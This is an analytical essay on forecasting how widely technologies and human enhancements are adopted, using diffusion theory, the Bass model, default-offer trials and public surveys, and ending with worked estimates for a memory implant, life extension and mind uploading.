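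Cosmetic injections do not fit the first route well. They share most of the advantages of chatbots, yet few Americans had tried them by 2016. The difference may be how many people want the result, which the table leaves out. A chatbot can help with almost any written task, and well over a third of American adults are obese, but perhaps far fewer people want smoother skin enough to pay for it several times a year.

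An option can be reversible and have no substitute and still attract few people, as cryonics shows. Members can cancel at any time, and nothing else on sale offers a chance of being revived, but neither fact matters much to someone who expects the procedure to fail.

Comparisons within one technology are more informative than comparisons between technologies, because fewer things differ. For example, young deaf children are more likely to get implants in Australia than in Germany. The device is the same and both countries largely cover its cost, so price and reversibility can't easily explain the difference, and the advice parents receive is a likelier reason.

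Eight chosen cases cannot settle what causes fast uptake. If a coin toss decided whether each of the eight options had a certain feature, there would be a 7% chance that the feature separated the fast options from the slow ones with at most one exception, in either direction. With seven such features, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40%. The real features also tend to occur together. Operations, for example, usually cost a lot, take a lot of effort and are hard to undo, so we can't tell from the table which of these puts people off.

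### Rogers's five attributes

Researchers were asking why some innovations spread faster than others long before most of these options existed. The best-known answer comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, a book whose first edition appeared in 1962. It names five attributes:

- **Relative advantage:** how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces.
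- **Compatibility:** how well it fits people's values, experience and needs.
- **Complexity:** how hard it seems to understand and use.
- **Trialability:** how easily people can try it on a small scale.
- **Observability:** how easily others can see the results.

Innovations spread faster when they improve on existing options, fit users' values and needs, can be tried first, and have visible results. Complexity slows adoption. Adoption depends on how potential users see these five attributes, even if experts see them differently. In the studies that Rogers reviewed, the attributes accounted for 49% to 87% of the variance in how quickly innovations spread.

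Those percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Most of the studies covered American commercial farmers and farming methods, and most measured perceptions after the innovation had spread. A farmer who has grown a new kind of corn for years may call it simple and profitable because of that experience. Rogers called this "postdiction" and recommended measuring perceptions before people decide whether to adopt.

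Cryonics fits Rogers's theory well. He noted that people are slow to take up preventive innovations, such as insurance and seat belts, because the reward comes at some unknown future time and is hard to observe. Cryonics has both problems in an extreme form. Chatbots, which spread quickly, also fit the theory on most counts, since they are simple to use and free to try.

Cochlear implants for babies fit poorly with the five attributes Rogers used to explain how fast innovations spread. Parents can't try one out, the treatment is complex, and many Deaf people consider it incompatible with their values. Rogers recognised that "change agents", such as advisers and health workers who promote an innovation, also affect how fast it spreads. But he treated their efforts as a separate influence from the five attributes, and noted that hardly any research had compared the size of the two influences.

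Laser eye surgery also fits the theory poorly. Its purpose is easy to understand, it suits the many people who dislike glasses, and patients can describe the results to their friends the next day. It clearly fails only on trialability, yet uptake stalled. Most people with good glasses probably see little relative advantage in surgery, which could explain the stall within the theory, but an explanation of this kind is always available after an option has failed. It tests the theory only if researchers measure perceived advantage beforehand.

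The attributes were also meant to explain how quickly an option spreads, so they are little help in predicting how many people will eventually take it up. An option can spread quickly among the people who want it and then stop, as laser surgery did.

*Diffusion of Innovations* (El Malouf and Bahemia, 2023), a review of the theory, lists criticisms that Rogers himself made of the research. One is "pro-innovation bias", the assumption that everyone should adopt an innovation quickly. Another is the habit of blaming individuals for problems in the system around them. Both would mislead a researcher studying adults who don't have cochlear implants. Some of those adults have good reasons to refuse, and in the British referral study most of the eligible adults had no recorded discussion of implants.

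In *Adoption of Human Augmentation Technologies for Non-Medical Applications*, Frascaria, Jaramillo-Dent and Latzer (2025) built on the theory to review 61 studies of digital devices that people wear or implant to extend their abilities. Current users were often highly educated and sympathetic to transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to go beyond human limits. Prospective users faced limited access and uncertain rules, and some had religious objections. A device that seems compatible with its first users' values may therefore seem incompatible with those of the next group, so early enthusiasm is a poor guide to how far it will spread.

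### Bass's model

The marketing researcher Frank Bass turned ideas like these into an equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on past sales of eleven household products. The model covers only people who will eventually adopt the product. In any year, each of them who has not yet adopted it has a chance of roughly p + qF of doing so, where F is the share of eventual adopters who already have the product, p is the tendency to adopt regardless of what others do, and q is the strength of imitation.

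With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, the chance is about 3% a year at launch, when nobody has the product to imitate. Once half the eventual adopters have it, the chance is 22% (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5). Sales speed up as more people imitate earlier buyers, then slow down because fewer eventual adopters are left. The result is an S-shaped curve:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

In this formula, t is the number of years since launch. With the same values, F is about 0.33 after 5 years and 0.81 after 10. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also gives a formula for when yearly adoption peaks, ln(q/p) ÷ (p+q), which is about 6.2 years here.

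The adoption curve is very sensitive to p, the coefficient of innovation, and q, the coefficient of imitation. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a textbook chapter, reports averages from 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and from 0.38 to 0.53 for q. With p = 0.0007 and q = 0.53, only about 2% of eventual adopters have adopted after 5 years and 21% after 10. Two forecasters could both use published averages and still differ almost twentyfold in their estimates of adoption by the fifth year.

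A high q does not prove that people copied each other. *Social Contagion and Income Heterogeneity in New Product Diffusion*, by Stremersch and a co-author, points out that an S-curve can also arise because people differ in how ready they are to adopt. If a price falls steadily, richer people may buy before poorer ones even if neither group influences the other. A sales curve alone can't distinguish social influence from such differences, but a randomised test can, like the one Meyer and colleagues ran on embryo screening.

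The values of p and q usually come from products that succeeded, and the eight technologies in this record are also survivors. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn warn in *The Bass Model* that forecasts based on such p and q values will look favourable for any new product unless the forecaster also allows for the chance of failure.

### Adoption ceilings

F approaches 100% even for an unpopular product, because it leaves out everyone who will never adopt. To get uptake among all eligible people, a forecaster has to multiply F by the adoption ceiling, the share of them who will ever adopt:

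uptake = F × adoption ceiling

An F of 0.81 means that just under 10% of eligible people have used the option if the ceiling is 12%, but 73% have if the ceiling is 90%.

Early sales are very weak evidence of which ceiling applies. The table shows two invented options that follow Bass's model exactly. Option A has a ceiling of 20%, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.45. Option B has a ceiling of 60%, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.40.

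| Years since launch | Uptake of option A | Uptake of option B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 7.7% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 17.7% | 35.5% |
| 20 | 20.0% | 59.3% |

Option B eventually gets three times as many users as option A, but for three years the two are practically indistinguishable, even with perfect records. A survey with a margin of error of two or three percentage points could not reliably distinguish them even after five years.

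Fits to real data also tend to put the ceiling too low. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, studied twelve innovations and re-estimated the model as each new year of data came in. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had already adopted, and it kept rising, on average by about 5% for every 10% rise in observed adoption. Even in simulations where the model was exactly right, the method could put the ceiling 20% too low and imitation 30% too high. Adding more factors to the model made the estimates less stable in the real cases they checked.

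Errors in estimating the ceiling, the final level of adoption, can be much larger when the data stop early. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, reports that some researchers distrust any estimate made before the midpoint of the adoption curve. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (2020) shows mathematically that if adoption depends mostly on imitation, nobody can learn the size of the market until at least two-thirds of the time to the peak has passed. In practice the wait can be longer. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about* (2019) compared solar adoption in several countries and obtained an adequate estimate of the ceiling only for Germany.

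Laser eye surgery illustrates a low ceiling. Its yearly total peaked in 2000, about five years after approval, which is close to the 6.2 years in the example. With those values of p and q, about 11% of eventual adopters adopt in the peak year. That gives a rough estimate of the ceiling:

750,000 patients in 2000 ÷ 0.11 = about 6.8 million people

6.8 million ÷ 50 million possible patients = about 14%

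The answer is close to the 10% to 13% estimated from 25 years of records. But the calculation requires knowing that 2000 was the peak, and in 2001 most people in the field still expected growth. A forecaster who shared their view would have estimated a much higher ceiling.

The simple model underestimates the number of surgeries after the peak. It treats the 6.8 million as a fixed group, which implies that only about 10,000 people a year would still have had surgery by 2015. The real number was in the hundreds of thousands, because new people turned 18 and became candidates every year. The ceiling for an option like this is better understood as a share of each generation.

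The ceiling on uptake can also move when the product changes. The pill version of Wegovy brought in new users, for example, although better lasers attracted few extra patients. Nobody can yet say whether cumulative uptake of GLP-1 drugs will level off at 20% of American adults or at 40%. A forecast of current use would have to subtract people who stop, and some versions of Bass's model described by Langrené and colleagues do this.

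Lilien and colleagues recommend estimating the ceiling separately, for example from a survey of long-term purchase intentions, and using sales data only for p and q. That avoids the problem with early sales, but surveys tend to overstate uptake. A forecaster could use the survey as an upper limit and past uptake of similar options as a check, but the range will usually be wide.

### Defaults and direct offers

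The way an option is offered can change uptake even if people's opinions of it stay the same. The best evidence for this comes from randomised trials.

*Patient choice in opt-in, active choice, and opt-out HIV screening* (Montoy, Dow and Kaplan, 2016) compared three ways of offering an HIV test to patients in an American emergency department. Staff told some patients they could ask for a test, asked others whether they wanted one, and told the rest they would be tested unless they declined.

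| How staff offered the test | Share who accepted |
|---|---|
| Available on request | 38% |
| "Would you like one?" | 51% |
| Tested unless they declined | 66% |

All three groups were offered the same test, and their attitudes to it should have been the same on average. Asking patients raised acceptance by 13 percentage points, and making the test the default raised it by another 15. An earlier survey of these patients could have predicted the result only if it had mentioned the wording of the offer.

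The default wording had a smaller effect on patients who reported behaviour that put them at high risk of HIV, because they had more reason to form their own view. If this holds for other options, defaults have the most effect on people who are close to indifferent.

Accepting an HIV test takes a moment, and the staff are already there. Chapman, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Opting In vs Opting Out of Influenza Vaccination*, tested a default that still required people to go to an appointment. They emailed employees of an American university about free flu vaccines, giving some an appointment they could change or cancel and others a link for booking one. The appointments helped, with about 45% of the people given one getting vaccinated, compared with 33% of those sent the link, but more than half of the people with appointments still went without the vaccine.

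Neither trial involved anything as serious as surgery or a prediction of an incurable disease, so adding 28 percentage points to a forecast for cochlear implants would be a mistake. For a major procedure, the realistic default is an appointment to discuss it. British hospitals could test this by randomly assigning eligible adults to an automatic implant assessment or the usual arrangements. The result would show how much of the low uptake comes from the lack of an offer, which hospital records alone can't establish.

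People who take up an option because of how it was offered may also be quicker to give it up. Rogers similarly found that paying people to use contraception increased the number of users but left some with less motivation to continue. This matters much more for a weight-loss drug than for a single blood test or vaccine, because a default could get more people to start the drug without much increasing the number still taking it two years later.

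## Forecasting human choices in a world reshaped by AI

AI may soon help scientists develop options far more radical than cosmetic surgery or weight-loss drugs. These could include implants that sharpen a healthy person's memory, treatments that add decades to life, and mind uploading (scanning a brain in enough detail to run the person's mind on a computer). Healthy people can't yet get any of these, so there is no data on how many would use them.

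A forecast of use combines the chance that an option becomes available with the share of people who would take it up if it did. Past uptake is evidence only about that share.

### What people say now

In March 2016, Pew Research Center asked 4,726 American adults whether they would want three enhancements for healthy people. Of these adults, 32% would want a brain chip that greatly improved their concentration and ability to process information, and 66% would not. For the other two enhancements, 35% would want synthetic blood that gave them more speed, strength and stamina, and 48% would want gene editing to protect their baby from serious disease. *AI and Human Enhancement* reports that when Pew asked about brain chips again in 2021, 20% wanted one and 78% did not.

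The fall from 32% to 20% may not mean that people changed their minds, because Pew also changed its description of the chip. In 2016 the chip brought a "much improved" ability, but in 2021 it only helped people process information better. YouGov (2024) found that only 11% of Americans would consider having a chip in their brain, and its account of the question mentions no benefit. The figure was 20% across 17 countries and territories, and 38% in India, where YouGov surveyed only city-dwellers.

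Another survey produced a much higher figure. In *Human Enhancement Technologies* (Immordino, Macis and colleagues, 2026), about 53% of 5,556 American adults surveyed in October 2025 said they would adopt an imagined technology if they could get it today. Each person read about one technology, and the researchers randomly varied what it was for, how it worked and how bad its side effects could be. The table shows how much each change affected the share who said yes.

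| Change to the description | Effect on the share who would adopt |
|---|---|
| Resists infections instead of treating ageing skin | +10.4 points |
| Improves memory and concentration instead of treating ageing skin | +5.2 points |
| Uses gene editing that children don't inherit, instead of an implant | +4.5 points |
| Uses gene editing that children do inherit, instead of an implant | +3.2 points |
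| Has a 1% risk of severe, lasting side effects instead of mild, temporary ones | −5.2 points |
| Takes people beyond normal levels instead of restoring them to normal | −5.5 points |

Going beyond normal put people off about as much as a risk of brain damage did. In 2016, Pew found a similar reaction to extreme changes. 47% called synthetic blood appropriate if it brought people up to their own peak abilities, but only 28% did if it gave them abilities far beyond those of any known human.

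Immordino and colleagues also asked people who had declined a health or memory technology whether a larger benefit would change their minds. Respondents could name a gain, up to ten more years of healthy life or a doubled salary, or say that no benefit would be enough. About 28% of everyone who read about these two kinds of technology said no benefit would be enough. Describing the technology as an enhancement raised that share by 8.2 percentage points, while severe side effects raised it by only 3.5.

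The researchers suggest that many of these people have a moral objection that no benefit can outweigh. That may be true of some, but ticking "never" is also easier than working out how many extra years of life would be enough. About 71% of all respondents had never heard of human enhancement technologies or knew little about them, so many of those who refused had probably only just read about them. The 28% is a reasonable estimate of how many would turn down the first version, but weak evidence of how many would still refuse decades later.

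The survey's 53% and Pew's 20% are less contradictory than they look. Immordino and colleagues described the implants as small devices "on or within the body", which sounds much milder than a chip in the brain. Their respondents also read that the chance of side effects was 1%, whereas about half of those in Pew's 2021 survey expected brain chips to cause unwanted changes to the brain "a lot" of the time. None of these surveys seems to have stated a price.

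Attitudes to longer life also depend on what people would have to do to get it. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 American adults for National Geographic. About 61% said they would stop their biological age at a particular year if they could. If the FDA approved the treatments, 42% would take a daily pill to make their cells behave like younger ones, 27% would take drugs that clear out worn-out cells, 22% would have their blood plasma diluted, and 18% would have aged organs replaced.

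As with laser eye surgery, more people wanted the result than would accept any one way of getting it. Some 64% would accept a shorter life to stay free of physical and mental decline, and 39% did not plan to spend any money on fighting ageing.

### Who has a brain implant

Brain-computer interfaces read signals from the brain to let a person control a computer or another device. About 120 patients in China have had one for more than a month, according to the neuroscientist Hong Bo, quoted in The Paper's *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026). Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) reports that the American company Neuralink has implanted its device in more than 30 people. BCI Intel's *How Many People Have Brain Implants?* (2026), an unsigned web page, put the world total at about 100 in March 2026 but probably missed many of the Chinese patients.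 The true number is probably in the low hundreds.

These people are patients, many of them paralysed, and no healthy person appears to have an implant for enhancement. Most joined clinical trials, so the total also depends on how many places researchers offered. China approved the first invasive system for ordinary clinical use in March 2026 (Chu, 2026, *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*). By November, doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions for it.

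Far more people have other kinds of brain implants. BCI Intel's total exceeds 200,000 when it includes deep brain stimulators (which treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease) and similar devices. People evidently accept brain surgery when they are ill enough, but we can infer little from that about what they would do when healthy.

### The case for slow or partial uptake

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organisations can change. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of the three, argues that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous, sometimes decades after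 it is invented, and that safety is a main reason.

Brain implants show how hard safety can be to establish. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviews the evidence and finds that the studies are small, that some patients appear in more than one, and that long-term follow-up is incomplete. Tu concludes that nobody should yet treat any of the designs as generally safe. More computing power can't fully solve these problems, because finding out what an implant does to a brain over ten years may take ten years. Testing whether a treatment adds 30 years to life would take even longer, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts a longer life.

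Neuralink has grown much more slowly than it planned. ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a tally kept by fans, compares the company's 2023 plans with what happened. Neuralink had told investors that 38 people would have its implant by the end of 2025 and 117 by the end of 2026. The actual total was 19 at the end of 2025 and a little over 30 in November 2026. The FDA has now allowed a larger trial, open to people with the nerve disease ALS, but has not approved the device for sale.

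The public would probably support careful testing even if it delayed enhancements. In Pew's 2021 survey, 83% said brain chips should have to meet a higher standard than medical devices do. Immordino and colleagues found that 44% wanted to keep the technology they had read about legal under tight control, the most common choice, while only 6% wanted to ban it.

Better AI could also make some enhancements less attractive. People can already use a chatbot to look up a fact or summarise a meeting, and future assistants will probably remember much more for them, all without surgery. Similarly, more comfortable contact lenses seem to have reduced demand for laser eye surgery, and AI assistants are likely to improve faster than contact lenses.

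### The case that the past is misleading

Many heads of AI companies think that AI will overwhelm these obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues disagree, but they also say that identifying an obstacle should be only the start of the analysis. They ask, for example, whether computer simulations could replace some drug testing and how regulators could work differently. If AI helps make trials much faster and no less reliable, past delays will be a poor guide to future ones.

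AI could also remove obstacles between wanting an option and using it. In the earlier example of seven steps, four in five people passed each one and only 21% completed them all. Suppose an AI assistant tells people about an option, checks whether they qualify, finds a clinic, arranges the money and reminds them to continue. If that raised the pass rate to 95% at every step except wanting the option, which stayed at 80%, the total would be:

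0.8 × 0.95⁶ = about 59%

Uptake would nearly triple without anyone wanting the option more. This would help most with options that people want but find expensive or tedious to get. It would do little for cryonics, because most people doubt that it works.

Lower risk might have a smaller effect than engineers expect. When Immordino and colleagues replaced severe side effects with mild ones, willingness rose by only about five points. But those answers had no consequences, and someone about to have brain surgery would probably care more about how severe the side effects were. Making an implant reversible might also matter. In Pew's 2021 survey, 59% found brain chips more acceptable if people could switch the effects on and off, and 53% if they required no surgery. Scientific American's *Americans Are Wary about Body-Enhancement Technologies*, by a Pew researcher, reports that 51% of respondents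 in 2016 found them less acceptable if the effects were permanent.

An enhancement could also reach healthy people through medicine. In 2021, 77% of Americans favoured brain implants to help paralysed people move, and 64% favoured them to treat mental decline in old age. A memory implant would probably go to people with dementia first, and doctors might then offer it to people with milder problems. Weight-loss drugs spread in a similar way, from diabetes to obesity, and doctors had years of experience with them by the time most users started.

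The effect of AI persuasion is harder to assess. An assistant with information about a user's health, finances and worries could make a better case for an implant than a leaflet could, and it could raise the subject with every user, as doctors do in hospitals where testing is routine. It could just as easily talk people out of a bad decision. Which of these it does may depend on who controls it and whether implant makers can pay for recommendations.

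People who dislike an enhancement may also feel unable to refuse it if colleagues who accept it remember more and win the promotions. In Pew's 2021 survey, 60% of respondents thought that most people would feel pressure to get a brain chip if chips became widespread, and 62% expected chips to make people more productive at work. Pew also notes that some American states have banned employers from requiring implants, though employers there could still reward whoever gets the most done.

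This argument assumes that people will still be competing for jobs in which a better memory matters. If AI does most of that work, an implant will bring less advantage. If the pressure became so strong that people who refused would lose their livelihoods, the implant would no longer be optional in any useful sense, so high uptake would be poor evidence that people wanted it.

### A forecast for a memory implant

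Suppose a company starts selling an implant that noticeably improves a healthy person's memory. The operation is quick, costs several thousand dollars and rarely causes serious harm. What share of American adults will have received the implant 20 years later?

The first step is to choose a reference class, a set of past cases that gives a starting estimate. The closest match for a memory implant is operations that healthy people pay for themselves. Cosmetic surgery reached 4% of American adults by 2016, and laser eye surgery reached roughly 10% to 13% of its candidates in 25 years. Nearly all adults could use a memory implant, so it makes sense to start between these figures, at about 7%.

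Three adjustments follow, each with a low and a high value to show how uncertain it is.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 4% | 7% | 13% |
| Usefulness of a better memory | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 3 |
| Objections to a device in the brain | × 0.3 | × 0.5 | × 0.8 |
| Help from AI and pressure from other users | × 1 | × 1.3 | × 2 |
| Result | 1.2% | 6.8% | 62% |

- **Usefulness.** A good memory helps in most jobs, whereas only some people dislike their nose or their glasses. But Immordino and colleagues found that a memory technology attracted only five points more than one for ageing skin, and phones and AI assistants are partial substitutes. The central value is therefore a modest increase of half.
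- **Objections.** In Pew's surveys, 62% called cosmetic surgery an appropriate use of technology, but only 35% thought brain chips were no different from other ways people try to better themselves. The second figure is 0.56 times the first. The questions were not the same, so 0.5 is a rough allowance.
- **Help and pressure.** In the flu vaccine trial, giving people a ready-made appointment raised uptake by about a third. That suggests a factor of 1.3 for easier access. The high value of 2 allows for pressure at work, which nobody has measured for an implant.

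The low and high results in the table are too extreme to use as a range, because they require every estimate to be wrong in the same direction. A better method treats the estimates as independent and combines their errors. On the high side, the calculation takes the natural logarithm of each high value divided by its central value:

√(0.62² + 0.69² + 0.47² + 0.43²) = about 1.13

e^1.13 = about 3.1

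6.8% × 3.1 = about 21%

The same calculation with the low values gives about 3%. If each pair of low and high values has about an 80% chance of containing the true value, so does the range of 3% to 21%.

In the four fairest comparisons from past technologies, the share of people who said yes was between 1.7 and 4.6 times the share who went ahead. Dividing the survey answers by those two numbers gives forecasts that serve as a separate check. For the survey by Immordino and colleagues, the starting figure is 50.5% (50.8% + 5.2 − 5.5), an estimate for a memory implant that enhances healthy people and has only mild side effects.

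| Survey | Said yes | Implied uptake |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Americans, 2024 | 11% | 2% to 6% |
| Pew, 2021 | 20% | 4% to 12% |
| Immordino and colleagues, 2025 | 50.5% | 11% to 30% |

The first two rows fit the range from the reference class, but the third suggests that the upper end of that range is too low. A cautious forecaster might therefore give a central estimate of 7% and a range of 3% to 30%. Another forecaster could reasonably adjust differently and get a central estimate of 4% or 15%. Writing down the steps lets others see which judgement they disagree with.

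The choice of reference class matters more than any one adjustment. If a pill could improve memory as much as the implant, weight-loss drugs would be a better comparison than surgery. Those drugs reached 15% of American adults in five years and were still spreading, so the starting estimate would be at least twice as high. The allowance for objections to a brain device would also no longer apply.

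### Availability and use

The forecast for the memory implant assumes that somebody sells it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people have estimated whether other radical options will exist. In 2024 the user will_aldred posted the question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. In November 2025 the forecast for mind uploading was 1%. On a related question, forecasters gave a 65% chance that radical life extension would be widely available within five years of AGI.

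Each question had fewer than 100 forecasters, and AI has advanced a great deal in the year since, but the large gap between the two forecasts is still informative. Based on these figures, most of the uncertainty about mind uploading over that period is about whether anyone can do it, while the public's choices matter much more for life extension.

Forecasting how many people will use a technology requires estimating uptake as well as availability. Suppose the life-extension treatment is a daily pill. 42% of people told National Geographic they would take one, and if that figure overstates uptake by the same factors as before, between 9% and 25% of adults would eventually take the pill if it became available. Multiplying by the 65% chance of availability gives an average forecast of 6% to 16%. This average combines two very different outcomes, because there is a 35% chance that the pill is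 not widely available and hardly anyone takes it.

There is little basis for a similar estimate for mind uploading. Cryonics is the nearest precedent, and very few people have signed up for it, but no cryonics patient has been revived. An uploaded person could talk to friends and relatives, which would remove much of the doubt about whether the procedure works. Those conversations would not settle whether the upload is the same person or only a copy, and some people would refuse for that reason alone.

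### Long lives and repeated chances

Twenty years is a short time for people who may live for centuries. Suppose that each year 1% of the people who have not yet used an option decide to use it. The share who have used it after *t* years is:

1 − 0.99^t

If a person has a constant 1% chance each year of taking up an option, the chance that they will have done so is 18% after 20 years, 63% after 100 years, and 87% after 200 years. An option that looks unpopular in any one year could eventually reach almost everyone, as long as people live long enough and keep reconsidering.

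This result depends on everybody having the same 1% chance of starting each year. The table compares that case with two other invented ones in which 1% of the whole population also starts in the first year. In one, only 15% of people would ever use the option. In the other, anyone might use it, but 4% of users give it up each year and may later start again.

| Years | Everyone might use it, and nobody can stop | Only 15% would ever use it | 4% of users stop each year (share currently using it) |
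|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 11% | 13% |
| 50 | 39% | 15% | 18% |
| 100 | 63% | 15% | 20% |
| 200 | 87% | 15% | 20% |

Laser eye surgery looks more like the second case than the first, because the number of patients fell once the keenest people had been treated. But a person's reasons for refusing may not last a century. Someone may lose the partner who objected, change religion or find their memory failing, and the option will probably improve in the meantime.

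The last column shows why it matters whether people can reverse their choice. The number of people using a reversible option levels off once as many are stopping as starting, whereas anyone who takes up an irreversible option, even in a moment of enthusiasm, adds permanently to its total. Irreversible options may attract fewer people each year, since many dislike permanence, but over a very long time they could still end up with more users.

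Longer lives could also slow the spread of new technologies, which often happens partly because younger people replace older people who never wanted them. Older Americans, for example, are much less likely than young adults to use chatbots. If they lived for another century, their habits would affect the overall rate of use for much longer.

With life extension, the share of survivors who chose it also grows over time, because people who refuse it die sooner. If 200 of 1,000 people aged 50 take a treatment that lets them live to age 200, and the rest all die by 110, only those who took it will be left after sixty years. Uptake would have been 20%, but a survey of the survivors would find that all of them had chosen the treatment.

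### Small groups that grow

A choice made by very few people can have large effects if those people can be copied. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson imagines a future in which computers can run copies of human brains, which he calls ems. An em that is good at its job can be copied many times, and each copy can start work at once. Hanson argues that ems would soon vastly outnumber ordinary humans and do nearly all the work, and that most would be copies of a few unusually productive people.

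The arithmetic does not require many people to choose uploading. Another Metaculus question asked how many digital people there would be five years after AGI, if there were any. The median forecast was 375,000, with a range from 659 to 377 million. A population of 375,000 would be less than 0.005% of the 8 billion people now alive. But it would have to double only 15 times to exceed 8 billion:

375,000 × 2¹⁵ = about 12.3 billion

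If the number doubled every year, that would take 15 years, even if nobody else chose to be uploaded. A forecaster could then correctly say that almost everyone had refused uploading if asked about its popularity, and that most minds were uploads if asked about the population.

Economic growth can have a similar effect without any copying. Suppose 5% of people have an enhancement and at first earn 5% of all income. If their total income grows 5% a year faster than everyone else's, they will earn half of all income after about 60 years. Even if the other 95% never want the enhancement, their economy will depend more and more on people who have it.

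Hanson's argument is weakest on how fast the minority would grow. Every copy needs a computer to run on, and the original person might not want to be copied. Governments could also limit copying, or refuse to let copies own property or take jobs. If the 375,000 doubled every ten years instead of every year, they would need about 145 years to outnumber today's population, which would give everyone else much longer to decide whether to allow copying.
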